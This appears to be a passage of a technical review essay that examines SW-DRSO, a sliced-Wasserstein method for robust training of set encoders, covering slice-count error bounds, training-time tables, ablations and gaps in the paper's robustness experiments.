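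Perpendicular directions reduce this error. If there are $d$ of them, the squares of the components of $t$ add up to $\|t\|^2$, so the measured distance is exact for every translation. Using 32 perpendicular directions in 128 dimensions reduces the error only from 25 to 21 per cent.

Nietert and colleagues bound the error for a broader class of distributions. They assume log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a convex region. For $SW^2$, the part of their bound that depends on the number of slices is proportional to

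$$\frac{\|m_1-m_2\|^2+s_1^2+s_2^2}{\sqrt{Rd}},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the means of the two distributions and $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ are their largest variances in any direction. If the numerator stays fixed, the error shrinks as the dimension grows, which they call a blessing of dimensionality.

This has limited benefit for a threat model, because the relative error determines how reliably a program can tell whether a perturbation is inside the ball. For a fixed shift, $SW^2$ also shrinks as $d$ grows, and the relative error rises towards $\sqrt{2/R}$. In one experiment, Nietert and colleagues compared a Gaussian with a copy shifted by 2 in every coordinate, and the error grew with the dimension. The true $SW^2$ here is 4 in every dimension, and the formula for translations implies that the error from slicing levels off at $4\sqrt{2/R}$, or about 0.57 with 100 slices.

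Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, ask how many slices are enough. Their method judges image generators by the sliced distance between embeddings of real and generated images. For two given sets in a region of diameter $D$, their argument implies that the error of $SW^2$ is at most $\xi$ with probability $1-\delta$ if

$$R\ge\frac{D^4}{2\xi^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With $D=1$, an error of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, about 18,400 slices are enough. They also prove a guarantee for every pair of $n$-point sets at once:

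$$R\ge\frac{2D^4}{\xi^2}\Big[2nk\log\frac{16AD^2}{\xi}+\log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big].$$

Here $k$ is the intrinsic dimension of the data, meaning the dimension of the surface on which the points lie, and $A$ describes the complexity of that surface. The formula does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space. But for 1,024 points, $k=3$ and $A=1$, it requires over 900 million slices.

The difference between the two numbers matters for robustness. Random corruption doesn't depend on which slices the program uses, so the guarantee for a given pair applies. An attacker who knows the slices can look for the set on which they are most misleading, so only the guarantee for every pair covers this case. The number of slices given for that guarantee is sufficient, but far fewer may be enough in practice.

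Gallegati and colleagues note that they can't evaluate their formula for real embeddings, because the geometric quantities in it are generally unknown. They instead tested between 10 and 20,000 slices on several datasets and kinds of image damage. They used 512 slices for their comparison with human ratings, in spaces of 768 and 3,072 dimensions. The formula for translations gives a relative error of about 6 per cent for that number of slices. That error is reasonable for ranking image generators, since nobody in that experiment was searching for images that exploit the slices.

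### Directions that the slices miss

If a program uses fewer than $d$ fixed slices, some direction is orthogonal to all of them. Moving points any distance in that direction changes none of their projections, so the measured distance is 0. With 32 slices in 128 dimensions, such directions form a space of at least 96 dimensions. The ball defined by these slices is therefore unbounded, although the true sliced ball is bounded.

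In SW-DRSO, the encoder and the measured distance use the same slices, so a movement that the distance misses doesn't change the embedding or the prediction. The model is completely robust to such movements, but it can't use information in the directions that the slices miss. If one of these movements changes the correct label, the model will misclassify either the original set or the changed one. Layers before the encoder can reduce this problem by learning to put useful information into the directions that the slices cover.

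Fixed slices are a greater problem for comparing different models. For example, a classifier that averages all the elements responds to movement in every direction. An attacker whose budget depends on 32 fixed slices could move the elements any distance without using any of that budget, and could probably defeat that classifier, while SW-DRSO's output would not change.

Even with at least $d$ slices, the measured distance can be much smaller than the true sliced distance. For random slices in a high-dimensional space, the measured length of the least visible shift is about $1-\sqrt{d/R}$ times its true sliced distance. With 256 slices in 128 dimensions, this ratio is 0.29, so an attacker could move the whole set 3.4 times as far as the ball should allow. Raising the ratio to 0.9 takes about 100 slices per dimension, or 12,800 in total. Perturbations other than shifts can still go undetected.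 For example, if the slices are the coordinate axes, moving two points from one diagonal pair of corners of the unit square to the other gives a measured distance of zero.

Drawing new slices for each measurement prevents an attacker from planning around them. If one sample of 32 slices misses a shift, the next sample is very unlikely to miss it too, and on average the new slices give the correct squared distance. Redrawing slices is harder inside an encoder, because a predictor learns a weight for each coordinate of the embedding, and that coordinate would describe a different direction after each draw. Chen and colleagues call their slices Monte Carlo projections but don't specify whether they draw them once or repeatedly.

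One solution is to keep fixed slices in the encoder and use many new ones to check whether a perturbation is admissible. For a cloud of 1,024 points in 128 dimensions, a check with 10,000 new slices takes about 1.4 billion operations, roughly an eighth as many as exact transport. This is a much smaller saving than with 256 slices.

### Maximum, weighted and learned slices

Another way to avoid missing a direction is to use the max-sliced distance, which is the largest Wasserstein distance between the projections in any single direction. A shift by $t$ then has distance $\|t\|$ in any number of dimensions. However, finding the maximizing direction is a nonconvex problem.

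Nietert and colleagues analyse a common way to search for it:

1. Choose a starting direction and sort the projections of both sets.
2. Keep the resulting pairs fixed and compute how the squared distance changes with the direction.
3. Take a step that increases the distance, then bring the direction vector back into the unit ball if it has become too long.
4. Sort again and repeat.

For log-concave data, they prove that this method gets close to a point where the distance is nearly stationary, using a number of operations proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4}n\log n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Halving the tolerance multiplies this bound by 16. In a test with 500 points, the method was much faster than two more complicated algorithms. But the guarantee is only local, and the algorithm they describe for finding the global maximum needs exponentially more evaluations as the dimension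 grows. A local search can return a distance that is too small, and a program relying on it would then accept perturbations outside the ball.

The max-sliced distance is also more sensitive to sampling variation than the average sliced distance. A scanner may pick different points each time it records the same undamaged object. For log-concave distributions, Nietert and colleagues prove that the average sliced distance between a sample of $n$ points and the full distribution is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, with no extra factor for the dimension. Their bound for the max-sliced distance grows with the dimension, because the maximum is taken at the direction in which the sample differs most from the distribution. A small ball in the average sliced distance can therefore include a new scan of the same object more easily than a max-sliced ball of the same radius.

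Energy-based slicing is a compromise that requires no search. It draws random directions and gives more weight to those with a larger projected distance, often through an exponential function. In the earlier example of the unit square with one corner moved, equal weights on the four slices gave a distance of 0.66. Exponential weights give 0.76, and the maximum over the slices is 1, which here equals the full Wasserstein distance. Nguyen and colleagues state that the three sliced distances always come in this order and never exceed the full distance. The weights apply only to the sampled slices, so they cannot recover a direction that no slice covers.

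After training, learned slices take no more computation than random ones. But training on clean data favors directions that help with clean predictions, and a corruption may move elements in other directions.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much information slicing loses by classifying point clouds of ten kinds of object, using the most similar clouds among 500 training examples. With the exact Wasserstein distance and one neighbour, accuracy was 83.6 per cent, while the best single sliced distances reached only about 72.5 per cent. Accuracy rose to 82.8 per cent when they estimated the Wasserstein distance as a weighted sum of three lower and three upper bounds, with weights fitted on ten clouds. This estimate recovers most of the lost accuracy with little computation, but it can be too low for some pairs, and an attacker could look for those.

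### Training times on LiveJournal

Chen and colleagues measured training time on LiveJournal, one of the two social network datasets in their ranking task. They scored accuracy by Recall@10, the percentage of truly similar sets that appear in the top ten results. The table compares SW-DRSO with versions that replace either the distance or the search. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

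| Version | Minutes per epoch | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| SW-DRSO | 15.6 | 74.86 |
| Sinkhorn instead of slicing | 21.5 | 74.81 |
| Worst single neighbour instead of a mixture | 18.4 | 74.45 |
| Random search, 2 rounds | 21.7 | 69.45 |
| Random search, 5 rounds | 23.5 | 70.56 |
| Random search, 10 rounds | 27.4 | 71.13 |
| Random search with a distance limit, 2 rounds | 22.6 | 69.52 |
| Random search with a distance limit, 5 rounds | 24.8 | 71.81 |
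| Random search with a distance limit, 10 rounds | 28.1 | 71.74 |

Replacing Sinkhorn with slicing saved 5.9 minutes, or 27 per cent. Accuracy differed by 0.05 points, which is too little to favour either version, especially as Chen and colleagues give no measure of variation for this comparison. The Sinkhorn version changed both the encoder and the distance that defines the ball, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from each.

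Slicing needs more operations per pair for sets of this size, so the operation count can't explain the saving. Part of the saving may come from reusing embeddings, and part from avoiding Sinkhorn iterations, which must run in sequence. Chen and colleagues don't report how many iterations they used, and the gap might be smaller with fewer iterations or faster code.

The version with the worst single neighbour, which they call the discrete adversary, keeps the sliced encoder and replaces only the search. It took 2.8 minutes longer than SW-DRSO. Their own cost formula doesn't predict this. For a minibatch of $B$ sets, it gives

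$$B\,C_{\text{enc}}+B^2m+BT\,(C_g+Km+K\log K),$$

where $C_{\text{enc}}$ is the cost of encoding one set, $C_g$ the cost of running the predictor and computing its gradient, and $m=RH$ the length of an embedding. $K$ is the number of neighbours and $T$ the number of ascent steps. The term $B^2m$ is the cost of finding neighbours, which both versions need. On LiveJournal, $K=4$ and $T=2$, so finding neighbours takes more operations than mixing them whenever a minibatch has more than eight sets.

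The discrete adversary then has to run the predictor on four neighbours. SW-DRSO runs it on two mixtures but also computes gradients, which usually take longer than the prediction. The two searches should therefore take a similar amount of time, and the 2.8 minutes may be due to details of the code.

Searching among stored embeddings saves more time. Projected gradient descent on the elements of a set would rerun the encoder at every step. Each step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so two of them would roughly triple the training time. SW-DRSO encodes each set once and adjusts only four weights. This saving comes from restricting the search to mixtures of neighbours, which is possible with any encoder that produces one vector per set.

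Random search was slower and less accurate. Every corrupted set it tries has to go through the encoder, and each extra round added about 0.7 minutes per epoch. At that rate, an epoch would take about 20 minutes even with no rounds, which is longer than with SW-DRSO, so sampling accounts for only part of the difference. Discarding candidates that were too far away in sliced distance added between 0.7 and 1.3 minutes, so testing whether a set is in the ball took little time compared with the rest of training.

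Chen and colleagues also grouped the sets by size and compared SW-DRSO with the sorted-projection encoder of Naderializadeh and colleagues and the Fourier embedding of Amir and Dym, two encoders that had no robust training.

| Elements per set | Fourier, minutes | Sorted projections, minutes | SW-DRSO, minutes | Sorted projections, Recall@10 | SW-DRSO, Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 11.7 | 12.1 | 14.6 | 71.44 | 74.65 |
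| 11–20 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 15.9 | 71.81 | 74.91 |
| 20–30 | 12.2 | 13.2 | 16.7 | 71.76 | 74.77 |
| Over 30 | 12.7 | 13.9 | 17.1 | 71.92 | 74.81 |

SW-DRSO took 21 to 27 per cent longer than ordinary training of a similar encoder, whereas two steps of projected gradient descent would be expected to triple the time. The extra time applies only to training, since a deployed model encodes each input once. By contrast, the randomized smoothing that Levine and Feizi used for images needs thousands of noisy copies for every certified prediction. The sorted-projection encoder did about as well as the best random search or better, without any robust training. Random search is therefore a weak baseline, and beating it is little evidence that the barycentric adversary is good.

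SW-DRSO's training time rose by only 17 per cent from the smallest sets to the largest. Much of the computation evidently doesn't depend on set size, which makes sense because every embedding has 4,096 numbers whether the set has five elements or fifty. Chen and colleagues don't say whether each group contained the same number of sets, so the times may not be strictly comparable. They also give no Sinkhorn times for these groups or for point clouds of 1,024 points, where slicing should save the most time.

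## What the robustness experiments show

SW-DRSO takes about a quarter longer to train than a similar encoder without robust training, but it was more accurate on all seven datasets that Chen and colleagues used. On five of them, however, its gain on clean sets was similar to or larger than its gain on heavily corrupted ones, so much of the improvement may have little to do with robustness.

### Four tasks with random corruption

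Chen and colleagues hold back a fifth of each dataset for testing and a fifth of the remainder for tuning. All models train on clean sets. In the tuning and test data, half of the sets are clean, 30 per cent are mildly corrupted and 20 per cent are severely corrupted. In the first three tasks below, a set of $n$ elements receives $pn$ random changes, with $p=0.1$ for mild corruption and $p=0.4$ for severe.

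| Task | Datasets | Score | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking similar sets | LiveJournal, Friendster | Recall@10 | Delete, add or replace elements of the query |
| Classifying point clouds | ModelNet40 | Accuracy | Replace points with random ones from the enclosing box |
| Expanding a topic | LDA-1k, LDA-3k, LDA-5k | AUC | Delete, add or replace seed words |
| Classifying aerial images | NWPU-RESISC45 | Accuracy | Add noise or black out rectangles |

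AUC is the probability that a relevant word gets a higher score than an irrelevant one, so random guessing gives 50 per cent. In the ranking task, the attacks perturb only the query and leave the sets to be retrieved clean.

In the severe condition, a typical ten-element query has about four changes, and a point cloud has 410 of its 1,024 points replaced. The point cloud test never removes a whole patch of the surface or shifts every point slightly.

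For aerial images, $p$ also sets the strength of the damage. The noise has a standard deviation of $255p$, which is about 26 brightness steps in the mild condition and 102 in the severe one. The rectangles cover a fraction $p$ of the image, and each covers 5 to 20 per cent of it. The task description mentions three operations but lists only noise and rectangles.

The nine baselines are set encoders with no robust training. They include mean and max pooling, the sorted-projection encoder of Naderializadeh and colleagues, the Fourier embedding of Amir and Dym, and the attention-based Set Transformer. Most kept the settings from their original papers, while SW-DRSO's settings were tuned on corrupted data, which may have given it an advantage. Each result is an average over five runs.

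### Gains on clean and corrupted sets

SW-DRSO uses nearly the same encoder as the sorted-projection baseline, so comparing the two roughly measures what robust training adds. The overall scores in this table weight the three conditions by their share of the test data, so half of each score comes from clean sets. The last three columns give SW-DRSO's advantage in percentage points.

| Dataset | Sorted projections, overall | SW-DRSO, overall | Gain, clean | Gain, mild | Gain, severe |
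|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveJournal | 71.69 | 74.86 | 3.38 | 3.13 | 2.70 |
| Friendster | 77.52 | 78.16 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ModelNet40 | 81.50 | 82.86 | 1.81 | 1.30 | 0.34 |
| LDA-1k | 70.03 | 73.31 | 2.01 | 4.42 | 4.74 |
| LDA-3k | 87.84 | 90.90 | 3.23 | 3.80 | 1.55 |
| LDA-5k | 84.68 | 88.46 | 2.89 | 4.81 | 4.47 |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | 51.21 | 53.03 | 2.57 | 1.46 | 0.46 |

On point clouds, SW-DRSO beat the best overall baseline, sorted projections, by 1.36 points. Two-thirds of that advantage comes from clean clouds. Under severe corruption, SW-DRSO's accuracy was 69.99 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.78, compared with 69.65 and 2.83 for the baseline. With roughly 490 severely corrupted clouds in the test data, that difference is fewer than two clouds per run. SW-DRSO also lost more accuracy between the clean and severe conditions, 16.3 points compared with 14.9 for the baseline.

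Chen and colleagues nevertheless mark the severe result as statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results, but don't specify what they paired. If they paired the five runs, the strongest possible result would be SW-DRSO winning all five. Two equally good methods would produce that result one time in 32, or about 3 per cent of the time. A two-sided test also counts five straight losses, which raises the figure to about 6 per cent, too high for significance at that level. The result could therefore be significant only in a one-sided test, and only if SW-DRSO won every run. The advantage is small, a third of a point, but it could be consistent, because both methods may do better or worse together when the test clouds change.

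The choice of encoder had a much larger effect. The next table gives accuracy in the clean and severe conditions for both classification tasks.

| Method | Point clouds, clean | Point clouds, severe | Aerial images, clean | Aerial images, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set Transformer | 86.17 | 47.81 | 59.48 | 23.06 |
| Max pooling | 85.49 | 54.08 | 55.43 | 27.53 |
| DeepSets | 85.80 | 57.60 | 56.12 | 25.21 |
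| RepSet | 85.09 | 60.63 | 57.19 | 26.88 |
| FSPool | 85.24 | 62.43 | 61.88 | 29.74 |
| Mean pooling | 84.85 | 63.97 | 56.83 | 29.46 |
| DIEM | 85.10 | 64.50 | 59.42 | 30.51 |
| Fourier embedding | 83.84 | 69.19 | 59.85 | 30.95 |
| Sorted projections | 84.51 | 69.65 | 57.76 | 31.43 |
| SW-DRSO | 86.32 | 69.99 | 60.33 | 31.89 |

On clean point clouds, the nine baselines score within 2.4 points of each other. Under severe corruption, their scores spread over almost 22 points, although none of them had any robust training. The Set Transformer has the best clean score and the worst score under severe corruption. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that attention is weak because outliers can attract too much of its weight.

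The two encoders that use sliced distances have the highest severe scores among the baselines in both tasks. One likely reason is that scattered replacements change the sorted projections of a set only slightly, as in the hollow sphere example. These scores are good evidence for building an encoder on the sliced distance, but they don't show that a ball in that distance is a good threat model, because neither encoder was trained against one.

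On aerial images, FSPool scored slightly higher overall than SW-DRSO (53.13 per cent against 53.03), doing better on clean images but worse on corrupted ones. Weighting the three conditions equally would put SW-DRSO ahead, 49.1 to 48.6, so the ranking depends on how much corruption one expects.

### Ranking and word sets

Severe corruption barely affects the sliced encoders in the ranking task. On LiveJournal, Recall@10 for sorted projections falls from 72.26 on clean queries to 70.55 on severely corrupted ones, even though about 40 per cent of the elements have changed. For mean pooling, it falls from 29.80 to 19.82. Sorted projections lose less than two points to corruption, so most of SW-DRSO's gain of about three points has to come from better ranking in general.

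Chen and colleagues claim that SW-DRSO has the smallest gap between clean and severe results, but their detailed results contradict this. On LiveJournal, the gap in Recall@10 is 2.39 points for SW-DRSO and 1.71 for the sorted-projections baseline, which also has the smaller gap at every other cutoff they report, from 1 to 100. On Friendster, the two gaps are almost equal. FSPool was also better than SW-DRSO at putting a truly similar set first on LiveJournal, with a Recall@1 of 23.28 against 22.51.

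The word sets provide the strongest sign of improved robustness. On LDA-1k and LDA-5k, the gain under severe corruption is well above the gain on clean sets, as one would expect if training against perturbations worked as intended. But these datasets are small. LDA-1k has 2,000 sets, which leaves about 80 severely corrupted ones for testing. In that condition, the gain is 4.74 points, while the standard deviations are over 7 points for both methods.

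Each condition contains different sets, which adds another source of variation. On LDA-3k, sorted projections scored 89.33 on severely corrupted sets and 87.48 on clean ones. Corruption is unlikely to have made the task easier, so the severely corrupted sets probably contained easier topics. Testing every set in all three conditions would have removed this problem with little extra work.

### Separating the encoder from robust training

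Chen and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time on LiveJournal. The table gives Recall@10 for each version.

| Version | Overall | Clean | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SW-DRSO | 74.86 | 75.64 | 74.63 | 73.25 |
| Random sets from the minibatch instead of mixtures | 72.92 | 73.81 | 72.63 | 71.13 |
| No robust training | 72.58 | 73.45 | 72.22 | 70.96 |
| Mean pooling instead of the sliced encoder | 69.55 | 70.23 | 69.17 | 68.43 |

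Removing robust training lowers the overall score by 2.28 points, and replacing the encoder lowers it by 5.31. Robust training helps almost equally in every condition. It adds 2.19 points on clean sets and 2.29 under severe corruption, so the gap between them shrinks by only 0.1 points.

This pattern suggests that the robust term mostly works as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely and so helps on new data of any kind. Training on mixtures of nearby examples could plausibly do this whether or not the mixtures resemble corrupted sets. The mixing seems to matter less than the choice of neighbours. Using random sets from the minibatch improves on ordinary training by only 0.34 points, while using the worst single neighbour improves on it by 1.87, to 74.45.

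The version without robust training should be close to the sorted-projection baseline, but it scores 72.58 while the baseline scores 71.69. The 0.89-point difference is more than a third of the effect credited to robust training, and it presumably comes from details such as tuning or how the encoder chooses its slices.

The results for mean pooling differ far more. The mean pooling baseline has a Recall@10 of 26.49 on LiveJournal, but SW-DRSO with mean pooling scores 69.55. Robust training adds two or three points to the sliced encoder, so it is very unlikely to add 43 to a simpler one. The version in the ablation probably has trained layers that the baseline lacks. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the 5.31 points credited to the encoder are uncertain too.

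They also combined the robust objective with other encoders, again on LiveJournal:

| Encoder | Recall@10, ordinary training | Recall@10, robust objective | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSPool | 67.75 | 67.81 | 0.06 |
| Fourier embedding | 64.19 | 68.45 | 4.26 |
| Sorted projections | 71.69 | 74.86 | 3.17 |

Chen and colleagues note that both alternatives score lower than full SW-DRSO, and infer that the barycentric adversary benefits from an encoder with the same geometry. The final scores are weak evidence for this because the alternatives also start lower. The gains over those starting scores are better evidence. The Fourier encoder, whose embedding distances also approximate the sliced distance, gained the most, while FSPool, whose learned weights change the distances, gained almost nothing. With three encoders and no measure of variation, this is only suggestive.

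### Other distances for choosing neighbours

If the sliced ball is a particularly good threat model, replacing its distance with another should reduce robustness. Chen and colleagues tried this with three distances from research on distributionally robust optimization: the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, maximum mean discrepancy, and the 1-Wasserstein distance. The KL divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes and ignores how far apart different outcomes are. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of two distributions after mapping their elements into another space.

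| Distance | Overall | Clean | Mild | Severe | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced Wasserstein | 74.86 | 75.64 | 74.63 | 73.25 | 15.6 |
| 1-Wasserstein | 74.72 | 75.32 | 74.21 | 73.10 | 17.5 |
| KL divergence | 74.45 | 74.92 | 74.14 | 73.87 | 14.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 74.09 | 74.86 | 73.60 | 73.07 | 18.7 |

Under severe corruption, the KL version scored highest, with 73.87 against 73.25 for the sliced-Wasserstein version, SW-DRSO. Its score fell 1.05 points from the clean to the severe condition, compared with 2.39 for SW-DRSO, and it trained 9 per cent faster. SW-DRSO scored higher on the clean and mildly corrupted sets, which make up 80 per cent of the overall score.

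All four versions use the same sliced encoder and train on mixtures of neighbours. According to the main text, they differ only in the distance used to select neighbours, so this is not a test of the original robust optimization methods. However, an appendix describes the KL method as giving more weight to difficult training examples, which would be a larger change. It's also unclear what the KL version compares. The KL divergence between two sets with no elements in common is infinite, so the program must apply it to something other than the raw sets.

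The four overall scores lie within 0.77 points of each other, and all are at least 1.5 points above the version with no robust training. On this dataset, including a robust term made more difference than the choice of distance. The table has no standard deviations. It lists an overall score of 74.72 for the 1-Wasserstein version, but the scores for its three conditions average 74.54 with the usual weights. That discrepancy is larger than the reported difference between this version and SW-DRSO.

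### What the tests leave out

None of the experiments uses an optimized attack, so they don't show how SW-DRSO would perform against an attacker searching for inputs it gets wrong. They also don't measure the worst-case loss or a tractable surrogate for it. Chen and colleagues write in the abstract on the conference website that SW-DRSO optimizes the worst-case loss, but in the paper's own abstract they refer to the surrogate.

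Testing with a single attack, even an optimized one, would leave some doubt about a model's robustness. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le and colleagues ran five attacks with the same data-distribution budget on one published CIFAR-100 model, and its accuracy ranged from 14.7 to 25.1 per cent depending on the attack.

In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, Ji (2023) set up a point cloud benchmark with attacks that add, shift or remove points, and noted that existing defences have trouble with kinds of attack that are new to them. SW-DRSO would be interesting to test on this benchmark because its threat model covers all three kinds of change with one radius.

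The experiments also lack a baseline trained against a norm ball, which would be easy to build for ModelNet40, where all the clouds are the same size. Researchers still work on norm balls for point clouds. For example, Zhou, Wang and Chen certify point cloud classifiers against $\ell_2$ perturbations in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*. Without this baseline, the results can't show that training against the sliced ball works better than training against the norm ball it is meant to replace.

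The experiments also omit two simpler defences. The first is training on randomly corrupted sets, the obvious choice because the test corruption is random. Chen and colleagues tried only a variant of this, the random search on LiveJournal. The second is deleting statistical outliers before classification, a common defence for point clouds that might remove many of the points the test scatters through the box.

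Finally, Chen and colleagues do not report the sliced distances between the corrupted test sets and their originals, so readers cannot tell whether these sets lie inside the balls that SW-DRSO uses in training. If most of them lie outside, the results concern corruption that the threat model does not cover. If they lie far inside, a smaller radius might have worked as well. A plot of accuracy against sliced distance would help to settle this, as would results from training with several values of $\rho$, but the paper includes neither.

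No other group appears to have tested SW-DRSO yet. The most closely related work, *Adversarial Encoding Perturbation and Synthesis for Set Representation Auxiliary Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has the same lead author. It also combines a sliced encoder with adversarial training, but does so to capture relations between sets, not to resist corrupted inputs.

### The sliced distance as a training loss

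Some defences for image classifiers use the sliced distance and have been tested against optimized attacks, but they don't use it to define which perturbations are admissible. One example is OTJR, the method in Le, Tariq and Woo's *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory* (2023). OTJR generates perturbations with projected gradient descent in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 and uses the sliced distance only in the training loss.

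For each minibatch, OTJR works as follows:

1. Attack every image $x_i$ inside the norm ball, which gives $x_i'$.
2. Run the network on both versions. This gives two sets of output vectors, one clean and one attacked.
3. Match the two sets by rank in each of several random directions.
4. For each attacked output, combine the movements towards its matches into one unit vector $\sigma_i$.
5. Train the network to classify the attacked images correctly, to bring the two sets of outputs together, and to react less to changes in the input along $\sigma_i$.

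The loss for a minibatch is

$$\sum_i\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i)+\lambda_J\Big\|\frac{\partial(\sigma_i\cdot z_i)}{\partial x_i}\Big\|^2\Big]+\lambda_{SW}\,SW(\mu,\nu),$$

where $z_i$ is the clean output, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the empirical measures of the attacked and clean outputs. The middle term is Jacobian regularization, which penalizes how strongly the output responds to small changes in the pixels. Earlier versions chose the direction at random, whereas OTJR uses the direction in which the attack displaced the output.

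The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. TRADES is a widely used training method that penalizes the difference between the model's predictions for each image and for its attacked version.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 86.54 | 45.77 | 59.77 | 23.28 |
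| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 83.19 | 50.73 | 53.61 | 24.32 |
| TRADES | 84.71 | 52.06 | 57.46 | 27.15 |
| Sliced distance, no Jacobian term | 84.26 | 51.97 | 57.69 | 24.35 |
| OTJR | 84.01 | 52.57 | 58.20 | 28.36 |

On CIFAR-10, the sliced distance without the Jacobian term did about as well as TRADES and 6 points better than ordinary PGD training. On CIFAR-100, it was nearly 3 points behind TRADES, and only the full method, OTJR, did better than TRADES. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, OTJR scored 8.91 per cent under AutoAttack and ordinary PGD training scored 8.98, though OTJR was 4 points more accurate on clean images.

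Slicing had a practical advantage over Sinkhorn here too. Sinkhorn adversarial training aligns the outputs in a similar way, but it needed 400 passes through the data on CIFAR-100, compared with 100 for the other methods, and failed to converge within 400 on Tiny ImageNet.

These tests are stricter than the ones for SW-DRSO, but they measure robustness to perturbations within a norm ball. The sliced distance compares one minibatch of outputs with another and does not determine which perturbed images are admissible. *Sliced Wasserstein Adversarial Training* (2024) likewise uses the distance to align clean and attacked representations, not to define the admissible perturbations.

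Aligning whole minibatches can also miss errors on individual images. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) points out that the Wasserstein distance between two collections of representations can't exceed the average distance between each clean representation and its own attacked version, and may be much smaller, because transport can match one image with another. If an attack swaps the network's outputs for a cat image and a dog image, the set of outputs stays the same and the sliced distance is 0, although both predictions are wrong. OTJR's classification loss penalizes these errors, and TRADES avoids the problem by comparing each image only with its own attacked version.
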